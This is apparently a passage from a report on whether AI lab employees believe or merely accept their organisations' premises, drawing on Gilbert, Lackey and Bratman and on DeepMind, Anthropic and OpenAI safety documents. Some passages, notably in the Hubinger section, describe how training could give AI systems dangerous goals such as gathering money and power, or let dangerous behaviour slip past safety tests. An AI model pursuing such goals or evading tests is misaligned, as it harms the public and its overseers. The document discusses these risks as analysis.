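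They may be right about groups in general, but a roadmap is an easier case than the stuffy compartment. The lab already existed and had a procedure for making decisions. When its managers approve the 2030 date, that approval makes it the lab's date, so there is no interval in which they could lose interest. They can choose or change the date for practical reasons. "Joint acceptance" describes this well and leaves open what anyone at the lab believes. Gilbert's argument applies better to views that nobody decided on, such as a feeling around the lunch table that of course powerful AI is coming soon.

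### The tobacco company

Jennifer Lackey thinks that accounts like Gilbert's fail because they don't distinguish what a group believes from what it lies about. Her example in *Group belief* is a lightly fictionalized version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful to health. The company prints this in its advertising and defends it against objections. By Gilbert's account, the company believes the position because the directors have jointly accepted it, so the company isn't lying when it states the position, even though it plainly seems to be.

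Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that the company isn't lying but is to blame for a mistake in forming its belief. Schwengerer argues that people are entitled to expect others to keep their beliefs in line with their evidence, and to expect a tobacco company to know the research on its own products. Either the company possesses the studies and has ignored them, or its directors have refused to adopt them as part of the company's evidence, and it lacks evidence it ought to have.

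This seems too lenient. The directors know that the advertisements are false and want smokers to believe them anyway. Describing this as poor handling of evidence leaves out the deception, which is most of what is wrong with it.

Gilbert's defenders have a better reply, which adds a condition to her account. A group believes what it has jointly accepted only if the members who made the decision think their method was likely to reach the truth. The directors chose their position for its effect on the company's finances, and they know that this method isn't suited to finding out about lung cancer. The company therefore doesn't believe its official position, and its advertisements can be lies.

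The same condition helps with roadmaps. Suppose the managers arrived at 2030 by collecting forecasts and arguing about them, and they think this method usually gets such dates about right. Then the lab may count as believing the date. If they picked 2030 so that every team would have the same deadline, the lab has only accepted it. The forecasting result gives Judith a reason to raise her 25% if she also thinks the method is reliable, though she could still stay at 25% if, for instance, she thought the managers had misunderstood her best argument. A deadline chosen for convenience would give her no reason to change her estimate.

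Lackey's own proposal, as *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) explains, is that a group believes something when a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their grounds for believing it are not seriously incoherent when combined. If she is right, outsiders who want to know what a lab believes have to find out what its leaders think, because they cannot learn it from the lab's roadmap.

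### What Judith owes her colleagues

None of these accounts requires Judith to believe the 2030 date. Even on Lackey's account, which makes the lab's belief depend on what its leaders think, a junior researcher who disagrees breaks no rule.

Gilbert does think Judith owes her colleagues certain duties of conduct. She must help carry out the team's joint work on the assumption that the date is right, and she is entitled to expect the same from them. She therefore may not secretly use a colleague's time to keep the six-year study going. When she speaks as a member of the team, she must not flatly deny that the date is right, though she may say "Personally, I doubt it." By saying this, she lets her colleagues know that she is briefly stepping outside her role and does not mean to reopen the plan.

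Gilbert's evidence for these duties is that people take offence when someone breaks them, a reaction she discusses in *Remarks on collective belief* (1994). If Judith announced in a planning meeting that AI won't match human researchers by 2030, a colleague might say, "But that's what we're all working from!" He would be complaining that she had let the team down, not that she was wrong about AI. This complaint would make no sense on the summative view, since people aren't obliged to keep quiet about their doubts just because most others in the room believe something.

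How much a shared view requires of people depends on its content. Gilbert and Pilchman say that a group committed to the view that the universe began with a big bang has to do little beyond not denying it in public, whereas people who collectively believe that smoking is bad have a reason not to smoke. The 2030 date is like the smoking belief because it affects which projects Judith can start. A premise about how the lab's existence affects the world might require almost nothing of her from day to day, but a great deal if the lab had to decide whether to stop.

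For Tuomela, Judith's duties would depend on her position. The managers who set the date ought to keep accepting it, and Judith ought at least to go along with it tacitly. These duties apply only when they are acting in their roles. Neither Tuomela nor Gilbert gives her a reason to repeat the date to the nephew who is deciding whether to start a doctorate.

### Disagree and commit

Some companies explicitly ask people to combine open doubt with full cooperation in this way. In his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2016, Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, recommended the phrase "disagree and commit". He gave the example of a new production proposed by Amazon's film and television studio. He told the team that he doubted it would be interesting enough and disliked the business terms, but they saw it quite differently and wanted to go ahead. Bezos wrote back at once that he disagreed and committed,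 and that he hoped it would become the most watched thing the company had ever made. He noted that the decision would have taken much longer if the team had needed to convince him.

The phrase "disagree and commit" is older than Amazon. People have credited it to Andy Grove at Intel and to Scott McNealy at Sun Microsystems, who is supposed to have told staff in the 1980s to agree and commit, disagree and commit, or get out of the way.

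In this report's terms, Bezos accepted that the production was worth making without believing it. The team needed his money and cooperation, not his belief. The rule is also more honest than demanding agreement, because everyone knows afterwards who had doubts and what they were.

Bezos, however, stated his objections before the decision, when the team could still take them into account. Judith joined after her team had adopted the roadmap, so she had to commit without having had a chance to disagree. The same is true of anyone who joins an organization with settled premises, and in a fast-growing company such people could soon be most of the staff. If nobody asks them what they think, the managers may assume the date has far more support than it does.

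### Where the reasons run out

Cooperation is a good reason for people to share a premise when they divide up work, as Judith's team does when it assigns projects for the coming year. In that meeting, Judith is like Bratman's host at dinner, who can assume out of loyalty that his accused friend is innocent, though he could not do so on the jury.

Suppose an AI lab assumes that its safety tests will catch any dangerous behaviour in a new model. It is reasonable to plan on this at a roadmap meeting. The people who run the tests can say when they will finish, and the people who build products can schedule a launch for the following week. Some months later, many of the same people meet to decide whether to release a model that has passed. They now have to ask whether the tests did catch everything. If a manager answers that the lab assumes they did, she is using the assumption as evidence for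 itself. The teams' need for a common schedule is not evidence that the model is safe.

A review of the roadmap raises the same problem. Judith's 25% had no place in the meeting that assigned the year's projects, but if the team is reconsidering the date, it should hear her estimate. She would fail her colleagues if she answered "2030, since that's our assumption."

People may find this change of attitude hard to make. Andersen (2017) quotes Gilbert as saying that scientists' collective beliefs can inhibit them from pursuing their own doubts and incline them to ignore evidence against the group's view. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives an extreme case in another fictional version of Philip Morris. Everyone in the company knows the evidence about lung cancer and believes it is a reason to put warning labels on the packets, but because of the financial and legal stakes,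 none of them would accept this as the company's view. On a strict joint acceptance account, the company does not have this belief, although every person who could act on it holds it.

Cooperation is also a weaker reason to accept an assumption when a mistake would harm outsiders. Judith's team could reasonably accept the extra loss of 1.5 units from the 2030 premise in the earlier calculation, because the team that bore the loss also benefited from better coordination. But releasing a model can harm the public too. Suppose the decision-makers are 95% confident that the tests caught every serious problem. Releasing the model would gain the lab 10 units, but an undetected problem would mean a loss of 40 for the lab and 1,000 for the public. If they assume the tests worked, the release is worth 10. If they allow for the 5% chance of a problem but count only the lab's losses, it is worth 10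 − 0.05 × 40 = 8, so the assumption seems to make little difference. If they also count the public's losses, it is worth 10 − 0.05 × 1,040 = −42.

These figures are invented, but they show how a premise can be nearly harmless to the people who accept it and very harmful to others. The public has not agreed to the premise either. On Gilbert's account, a joint commitment creates obligations among the people who made it. Judith's colleagues can hold her to the roadmap because she joined them in upholding it, but their agreement does not entitle them to risk anyone else's safety.

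People making a release decision need not reason only from their credences. In many courts, the judge tells jurors to presume that the defendant is innocent and to disregard certain kinds of evidence, even if they privately find it convincing. Like employees who accept an organization's assumption, jurors are working from premises that they may not believe, but the presumption of innocence exists to protect the defendant from a wrongful conviction. A lab could likewise require its managers to treat a model as dangerous until they have good evidence that it is safe. Managers who thought the model was probably fine would still have to accept the premise, for the public's sake rather than the lab's.

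A manager might object that a lab could never release anything if every doubter could hold out until convinced. "Disagree and commit" is useful here, once the people in charge have examined the evidence and decided. An engineer who opposed a launch because she thought the product was dull can reasonably help with it, as Bezos did with the television production. If she opposed it because she thought the model would hurt people, her commitment to her colleagues still gives her some reason to help. But Gilbert and Pilchman say only that a committed person ought to conform "all else being equal", and a serious danger to strangers can outweigh what she owes her team.

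## Do AI labs state their risk premises as assumptions or as beliefs?

AI labs publish documents about how they expect AI to develop and what they plan to do about its dangers. The wording of these documents shows whether a lab publicly presents its premises as assumptions or as beliefs, but not what its employees think, because "we believe" may state only the group's position.

A lab's choice between "we assume" and "we believe" doesn't reliably show which it means, because people say "we assume" about things they are sure of and "we believe" about things they only use for planning. A company is more likely to be accepting a premise as a working assumption if it gives a practical reason for using it, limits how long or where it applies, or says what would make it give the premise up. By these signs, labs mostly present their claims about how AI will develop as assumptions, but they treat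 the claim that a careful company should be at the frontier differently.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Google DeepMind gives the fullest list of premises. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan has five "core assumptions".

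| Assumption | Main evidence | Consequence for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues: developers will keep improving AI through learning and search, with more computing power and data | Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and this could plausibly continue to 2030; no rival approach looks as promising | Work on methods that fit the way companies train models today |
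| No human ceiling: AI will not stop improving when it matches the best humans | AI already beats people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures, and the researchers found no principled argument for a limit | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Uncertain timelines: nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and it could be by 2030 | Forecasts differ widely, and past forecasters have a poor record | Prefer measures that developers can put in place at short notice |
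| Accelerating improvement: AI that does research could speed up its own development | Some economic models and surveys of AI researchers support the possibility | Use AI to speed up safety work as well |
| Approximate continuity: AI will not make large, sudden jumps in general ability relative to computing power and research effort | Such jumps are rare in the history of technology, and scores on broad tests have risen fairly smoothly | Test safety methods step by step, and leave the risks of far stronger AI for later |

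In their summary, Shah and colleagues call such premises "assumptions and beliefs", and they offer evidence for each, as people do for beliefs. But they also give a practical reason for the first one, because they could not plan without a basic model of how developers will build AI. Bratman's soldier had the same kind of reason. Shah and colleagues consider evidence for this assumption only for the five years to 2030, partly because planning further ahead is hard in such a fast-changing field. They expect to revise some of their assumptions.

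They also explain what would follow if the first assumption were false. If progress with current methods stalled, much of their research would matter less, but so would the danger, because AI would have almost stopped becoming more powerful. If a new method replaced the current ones, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. An employee who doubts that current methods will last can therefore see why the company plans around them and what developments should lead it to change the plan.

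Some of the other assumptions are modest. Shah and colleagues assume only that highly capable AI is plausible by 2030. Even Judith could believe that and say it to visitors without misleading them. The DeepMind plan concentrates on measures that could be ready soon, but it also recommends investing in slower research, so a project like Judith's six-year study might survive.

The assumption about acceleration is similarly modest. In a simple model where AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, progress keeps speeding up if the returns to research, *r*, are greater than 1. Shah and colleagues report an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, the field with the best data, with a standard error of 0.15. That is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. In several other fields the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. They conclude that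 runaway progress is plausible and that the company should prepare for it. These estimates would not justify believing that it will happen, but they could justify a precaution. The plan does not need it to happen, so the earlier calculation, in which five premises at 80% each were jointly only 33% likely, does not apply to this list.

The plan depends on AI progress being continuous. If AI makes a large, sudden jump, it may acquire a dangerous ability before anyone has built a defence, whereas if AI doesn't accelerate, the company has only wasted some preparation. With the figures from the earlier example, a company should skip preparing for a jump only if it is more than 90% confident that there won't be one.

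Shah and colleagues call the evidence for continuity "relatively robust" but don't give a probability for it. They report that researchers can predict scores on broad tests to within about 20 percentage points when computing power increases tenfold. They acknowledge a few dramatic gains on single tasks, such as GPT-3's on mathematical word problems. Calling continuity an assumption makes the uncertainty clear, but having a practical reason to plan around it would not make the plan safe if the assumption were false.

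### Writing the assumptions down

Samuel Albanie co-wrote the paper and worked mostly on its section about assumptions. In Daniel Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, he says that some of these assumptions had been implicit in the team's approach to research. Writing them down made him ask what evidence there was for each, and in what circumstances the team would need to "throw some of this stuff away". For example, he says it is easy to mention continuity loosely in conversation and base research on it, but he found it helpful to work through the arguments and decide how plausible they were.

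Albanie calls the continuation of the current paradigm "a reasonable bet". Filan asks how much this assumption covers, and points out that a more specific one is harder to believe but justifies more research. Albanie says this is one of the looser ones. Developers could abandon the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without violating it, but creating AI by uploading human brains would violate it. Filan asks for a violation closer to current methods. Albanie suggests highly logical systems that don't rely on learning or search as today's do, but says it is quite difficult to think of good examples. Such a loose assumption is easy to believe, but it is also hard to tell when it has failed, which weakens the promise to reconsider it.

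At another point Albanie says he doesn't think the plan is anchored to 2030. Filan reads him the paper's passage about the five-year horizon, and Albanie withdraws the objection, adding that the team will very probably make a new plan within that time. The slip is minor, but it shows that even someone who helped write an assumption can forget its limits. Filan could remind him of them because they were written in the paper.

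### How a reader hears "probably"

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, lists goals that he thinks a company like his would have to meet as AI becomes superhuman. He warns that the list is not a commitment by Anthropic and that most people there would disagree with at least a few major points. He starts with seven assumptions, none of which he says is certain, but all of which he calls "plausible enough to be worth taking seriously when making plans". Planning on assumptions in this way is very close to what Cohen and Bratman mean by acceptance.

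One of the seven claims that Bowman calls plausible is that transformative AI, if it is possible at all, will "probably be developed this decade". He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely. A commenter on the forum LessWrong read "probably" as a probability above 50%, and thought that was a bit too high. The commenter was 98% confident that such AI was possible, so on this reading Bowman's sentence implied a chance of at least 0.98 × 0.5 = 49% that it would arrive before 2030. The commenter's own estimate was about 35%. But the commenter was also confused, because Bowman had only called the claims in his list plausible.

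If "probably" reports Bowman's own estimate, he and the commenter disagree about AI. But he may have been proposing that people plan as if the chance were better than even, as Lennertz's hiker does with her round figure for rain. The commenter could accept this proposal and still think the chance was 35%. They would then need to discuss whether the plan was a good one, and the 35% estimate would matter only to that question. The text fits both readings, since Bowman calls the claim an assumption but also calls the whole piece his own opinionated take.

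The commenter's reading is natural, because people who say that something will probably happen are usually giving their opinion. Bowman put his label at the top of the list, and anyone who quotes the sentence without that label will make it sound like a forecast. He could have prevented this by putting the label in the sentence, for example "We should plan for transformative AI this decade", and adding his own estimate. Outsiders could misread Judith's memos in the same way.

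### Assuming, believing and betting

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of the company's strategy, describes scenarios ranging from optimistic ones, in which existing safety techniques are largely sufficient, to pessimistic ones, in which making very advanced AI safe is essentially impossible. Because signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic says it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" unless it has enough evidence that it is not.

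This is acceptance with a practical reason and a condition for giving it up. Like the presumption of innocence, it protects people from a particular kind of mistake. It also gives outsiders a standard for judging the company's conduct, whatever anyone there believes. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, treats it as a commitment by Anthropic.

Anthropic states its expectation of rapid progress and very large effects from AI as a belief, giving a rough probability and a reason to distrust it. It says the whole picture "may be completely wrongheaded", but adds that "we tend to think it's more likely than not" and that working on AI may have biased this judgement. It calls its research plans "short-term bets" that it is prepared to change.

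"Bet" is a useful word for a premise that people act on without being sure it is true, but it does not show how likely they think the premise is. A person can sensibly bet on something improbable if the possible gain is large enough relative to the stake.

A company can also commit a great deal to a premise it describes as uncertain. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that repeatedly testing and retraining an early AGI system would probably produce a safe one. It says "We are not certain of this hypothesis", but the hypothesis had already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research, and the company was hiring for several teams, two of them new, to develop the approach. People who join these teams, like Judith, work from a premise the company has already adopted, and their jobs partly depend on it.

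OpenAI admits uncertainty in more general terms. *How we think about safety and alignment* says "We don't know what the future will look like" and lists the principles that currently guide the company, starting with "Embracing uncertainty", but this doesn't tell readers which premises OpenAI is using. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a sentence from the same statement, under the heading "iterative development", that calls the steady growth in AI models' usefulness "an advantage for safety". The sentence takes it for granted that the growth has been steady. People can check that claim about the past, but a plan to make AI safe step by step also depends on steady growth in the future. Shah and colleagues call that an assumption and defend it over several pages.

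This commenter was discussing *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. The post challenges three assumptions that he finds in OpenAI's statement: AI will remain a "mere tool", it will not disrupt normal economic life, and its progress will not involve "phase changes". He says that only the third is explicit. This is a critic's reconstruction, and OpenAI might not agree that it relies on the other two. But when a company leaves a premise unstated, its staff can't openly accept it for the company's purposes or say that they doubt it.

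The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, makes another criticism in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, companies should wait to build it until they know how to prevent this. MIRI says OpenAI instead treats uncertainty as a reason to forge ahead and learn along the way. Whoever is right, uncertainty alone doesn't settle what to do. In 2023, Anthropic responded to it by continuing to allow for the pessimistic scenario, while Shah and colleagues chose to prepare for early AGI. A company that decides to learn along the way also needs the premise that it will notice its mistakes in time to correct them.

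A writer who leaves out "we believe" may still be stating a belief rather than an assumption. An essay on OpenAI's website says flatly that the core problem in AI research is alignment, or getting AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Its author writes as "I", so readers can take this as a personal opinion, but they can't safely do the same when a company makes a flat statement as "we".

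In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI also says it must be ready to update its positions as it learns more, and promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes this as reserving the right to change course. It reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the example of the company's early model GPT-2, whose release had caused worries that later seemed overblown. A promise to explain changes is useful, but it applies only after the company has changed its mind. Shah and colleagues named in advance two developments that would undermine their first assumption, which makes it easier for others to check whether evidence or convenience led to a change.

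### The premise about being at the frontier

The claim that a cautious lab should be among those building the most powerful AI is less clearly marked as an assumption or a belief than the claims about how AI will develop. None of DeepMind's five assumptions is about whether the company should build AGI. Shah and colleagues do say that if one incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much", but they leave such questions of governance out of their plan. That is reasonable in a technical paper, but it means the list omits a premise that helps justify building AGI.

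Bowman left it out of his list of assumptions as well. He later says that staying close to the frontier is "perhaps our top priority" in the first phase of his plan, subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints. A commenter called aysja objected that this was by far Anthropic's most important strategic choice, yet Bowman had not explained why it was right. Bowman had written that the company would lose most of its opportunity to contribute without access to frontier technology, and that it could show safety was commercially practical by staying near the frontier safely. But these reasons don't answer two other questions aysja asked: whether the benefits were worth the danger of advancing AI, and whether a company slightly behind the frontier could do the same safety work.

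Anthropic had argued for the premise at more length in 2023. It said "we believe it's necessary" to do safety research on frontier systems, because the most serious dangers might appear only in AI close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that such research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. Anthropic presented the premise as a belief and did not say what would show it to be wrong.

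The wording is more tentative in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants its AI model Claude to have. Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers potentially very dangerous "a calculated bet". It says it believes that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

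In this sentence, Anthropic says which labs it believes should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless, but does not assert that it is. The company is already building such AI, though, so in practice it treats the condition as met, as Judith's team does with its date. An employee could believe the conditional claim and still doubt the condition, for instance because she thinks other companies would slow down if Anthropic did.

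The reason has also changed. In 2023 Anthropic stressed that safety researchers need frontier models to study, while the 2026 sentence is about which companies should lead, though it refers readers to the earlier statement. Evidence against one reason might not affect the other. If researchers found that smaller models were enough for all the important safety work, Anthropic could still argue that a careful company should lead, so outsiders would find it hard to say what would count as losing the bet.

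Anthropic could state the premise the way Shah and colleagues state their first assumption. It might say, "We assume that if we stopped, other companies would build equally powerful AI within a year. We would reconsider if our main competitors agreed to limits that outsiders could check, or if our own releases kept causing them to speed up." An employee who gave that assumption a 40% chance of being true could work from it without pretending to believe it, and she would know what evidence to bring to her managers if she thought it had failed.

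## Do lab employees believe these premises or only work from them?

Judith's work looks just like that of a colleague who is sure of the 2030 date, so evidence of what either believes has to come from behavior that depends on whether they believe the premise and that their job doesn't already require.

### Tests that could tell them apart

The most direct test would be a private forecast that is scored later. Suppose an outsider asks each member of Judith's team for a secret estimate of the chance that the 2030 premise is true. When the date arrives, the outsider fines each person in proportion to the squared difference between their estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the premise is true and 0 if it is false. If Judith reports her real credence of 25%, her expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.19. If she reports 90% to match the roadmap, it is 0.25 × 0.1² + 0.75 ×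 0.9² = 0.61, so her expected fine is more than three times as large. This gives her a reason to answer honestly, as long as her managers never see her answer.

An ordinary bet works for dates but not for human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. Instead, the other party can pay the worried person now, and she can repay more later if everyone is still alive. If she thinks extinction within ten years has a 10% chance, then ignoring interest, she should consider it fair to take $100 today and repay $111 (100 ÷ 0.9) after ten years. With interest at 4% a year, a fair repayment is about $148 for someone who sees no danger and $164 for her. That gap is small enough that someone could accept the higher repayment simply because she needs cash.

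Personal plans are also evidence. A person who was certain that AI would make money worthless by 2035 would have little reason to pay into a pension. But someone who gives extinction a 10% chance should keep paying, because she will probably grow old. A researcher's mortgage or pension therefore contradicts what he says about the danger only if he claims to be nearly certain, though critics sometimes treat it as proof of insincerity without that condition.

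Surprise is better evidence of what employees believe than their pension choices, because it is harder to plan. If 2030 passes without the expected AI, Judith's colleague, who believes the premise, will be astonished, but Judith, who only works from it, won't be. The advice employees give outsiders is useful evidence but not conclusive, because even Judith's colleague might recommend a six-year doctorate to someone who would enjoy it.

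An employer can also test belief by accident when it drops a premise, since what people then say about the premise can show whether they believed it. If the managers move the date to 2035 to fit a budget cycle, Judith and her colleague will both rewrite their plans, but he will still expect the AI by 2030 and may say that the managers have made a mistake. The test works best when the reason for the change is purely practical, because new evidence should change a believer's mind too.

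### When Anthropic dropped a pledge

Anthropic made a change of this kind in February 2026 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. In *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which introduced an earlier version, the company said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 abandoned several commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, summarizes the company's reasons. If Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare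 that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause.

The pledge itself was neither true nor false, but it made sense only on the premise that stopping when safeguards were inadequate would be safer than continuing, even if competitors continued. An employee who believed that premise in January should still have believed it in March, unless she had learned something in between that counted against it. An employee who had only accepted it could stop accepting it as soon as the policy changed.

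The best-documented employee is Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he had been pushing for the change and takes significant responsibility for it. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made the original commitments, and that he now thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of his post disagreed about whether he had changed his mind. One found his remarks consistent over the years, while another cited his earlier report in favour of "if-then commitments", which seemed to show a change. In either case, he argued against the company's policy while it was still in force, so he wasn't just repeating what his employer had decided. This is good evidence that he believes the premise behind the new policy, but little evidence about colleagues who had no part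 in the decision.

One commenter recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had "explicitly said" that it was a real commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The commenter is a critic and doesn't name the employees, so nobody can check what they say now. If some of them defend version 3.0, they may have only accepted the old policy for the company's purposes, or they may have believed in it and changed their minds when other companies failed to make similar promises. Karnofsky points out that the policy had always said Anthropic might revise key commitments in that situation. An employee who had read it that way could support both versions without changing her mind.

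Others may still prefer the old policy and not say so. Suppose 60% of those who still believe in it would keep quiet because they don't want to criticize their employer in public, and 80% of those who never believed in it would keep quiet because they have nothing to say. If an observer initially thinks an employee is equally likely to be in either group, her silence should lower the estimated chance that she still believes in the old policy from 50% to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or about 43%. Silence is therefore weak evidence, and it makes up most of the available evidence about what Anthropic's several thousand employees believe.

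### Hubinger's probabilities

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. In late 2025 he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues about a month earlier. He thinks today's models are mostly well aligned, but that making much more capable ones safe could still be as hard as the Apollo programme. In his view, researchers have not yet seen much evidence to rule this out.

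He gives figures from a talk in early 2024, in which he described three ways that AI systems might come to have dangerous goals. He put a 5–10% chance on catastrophic trouble from pre-training alone, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and 10–15% on later training that accidentally brings out a harmful character in the model. His highest figure, 20–25%, was for training that rewards models for getting results in the world over long periods, as a CEO's job requires, because gathering money and power helps with almost any long-term goal.

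Two years later, Hubinger had lowered the first figure to 1–5%, because much larger models had not shown this problem. He still worried about harmful characters, because those found so far had been easy to detect but later ones might be harder. He remained most concerned about the danger from long-term tasks, which was largely untested because companies had done little training on such tasks.

Hubinger lowered his estimate where the evidence was reassuring, kept it high where there was little evidence, and explained the difference. People normally treat their beliefs this way. Someone who was only working from a company premise would not need separate estimates for its parts. Hubinger also hedges: he calls using AI systems to do the hardest alignment research "a very good plan", but he wants people to work on the hard parts too, in case those systems arrive too late or are unsafe. Judith,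 who accepted her team's premise, stopped hedging when she gave up the six-year study.

The post is less informative about Anthropic's staff as a whole. Hubinger's job is to look for ways alignment could fail, and someone who thought alignment was easy would be unlikely to want that job. He thanks several of the company's senior figures for comments, so he was not defying them by publishing. He also says his view is close to the "Anthropic" one, which suggests that the company has a recognizable position but doesn't show how many of his colleagues share it.

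His figures are also hard to compare with later ones. If the three dangers he described in 2024 were independent, his estimates imply a chance of about 32% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80) to 43% (1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) that at least one would prove catastrophic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. An alignment failure could be catastrophic without killing everyone, and his earlier figures had no ten-year limit, so the difference does not show that he had become less worried.

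### Carlsmith before the job

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote down his views before his new employer could influence them. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains why he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He gave a double-digit probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He had the impression that he worried substantially more about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, leaders included. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

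He is less certain that the world is better off with Anthropic in it. He feels worse when he imagines AI development without the company, and he expects it to do good on balance, but he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He says his decision didn't depend on this, because his own work there might do good even if the company did harm overall. He also knows people whose work he admires at institutions he thinks are more likely to be harmful than Anthropic.

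An employee can therefore spend years at a frontier lab without believing that a cautious lab should be at the frontier, and most of her work doesn't even require her to accept that premise. She needs only the narrower premise that her own job does more good than harm, so the fact that someone took a job at Anthropic doesn't show that they believe in its strategy.

One reader replied that the essay was a complete justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith was "tying himself in knots" to justify taking the job. Another answered that Carlsmith simply weighed the objections differently. The essay can't settle this, because someone who was rationalizing might list the same reasons as someone who had weighed them carefully. But readers can compare what he does later with what he wrote. Carlsmith worried that a company could become an echo chamber and that he might pick up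 its views. He also worried that owning its shares would affect his judgement, and he said he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving. He did not promise to resist every change of mind, because he might learn something.

Carlsmith supported international limits on AI development before he joined Anthropic, and he still did after about eight months there. In July 2026 he signed a public letter asking for the means to set such limits, and referred readers to a longer essay he had published on the subject in March. This is only weak evidence that his views survived working there, because Anthropic endorsed the letter too. It would be more informative to know whether he is still unsure that the company does good.

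### A resignation and two replies

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports his reasons in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Coxon said OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build powerful AI first, on the theory that no competitor would be as responsible.

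This is close to the distinction between accepting a premise and believing it. A person who says AI could be catastrophic, and writes it in planning documents, but has not "internalized" it, may only be working from the premise. Or she may believe it without much feeling, as people believe they will die. Coxon spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, so he had some basis for judging its staff, but he gave an overall impression rather than a count.

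He resigned after four months, and his Anthropic shares would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation, which answers the suspicion that lab employees talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said about the danger and the race, but it doesn't show whether he was right or what his former colleagues think.

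Hubinger, one of those colleagues, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at more than 10%. Another, Samuel Marks, who leads a different research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are more worried.

Hubinger's "could" is compatible with thinking that humanity has nearly a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so his statement doesn't show that he believes the worst will happen. But Anthropic's 2023 strategy assumed only that a pessimistic scenario was possible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 10% plausibly believes that premise and doesn't need to accept it on the company's behalf.

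Coxon, Hubinger and Marks agree that the danger is serious, yet one resigned and the others stayed. They seem to disagree about whether a worried person helps by continuing to work at the frontier, a question on which the staff gave reasons but no probabilities. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which explains their behaviour without endorsing it. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about the later effects of competitive pressure. He also thought there was sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right about the paranoia, some employees do believe that worse developers would take Anthropic's place, but partly because the belief is useful to them.

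### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. A plain-text copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,134 first-day signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon, Hubinger, Carlsmith and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all signed. Six weeks later Coxon resigned and the others stayed, so people who signed the letter can hold opposite views about working at a lab.

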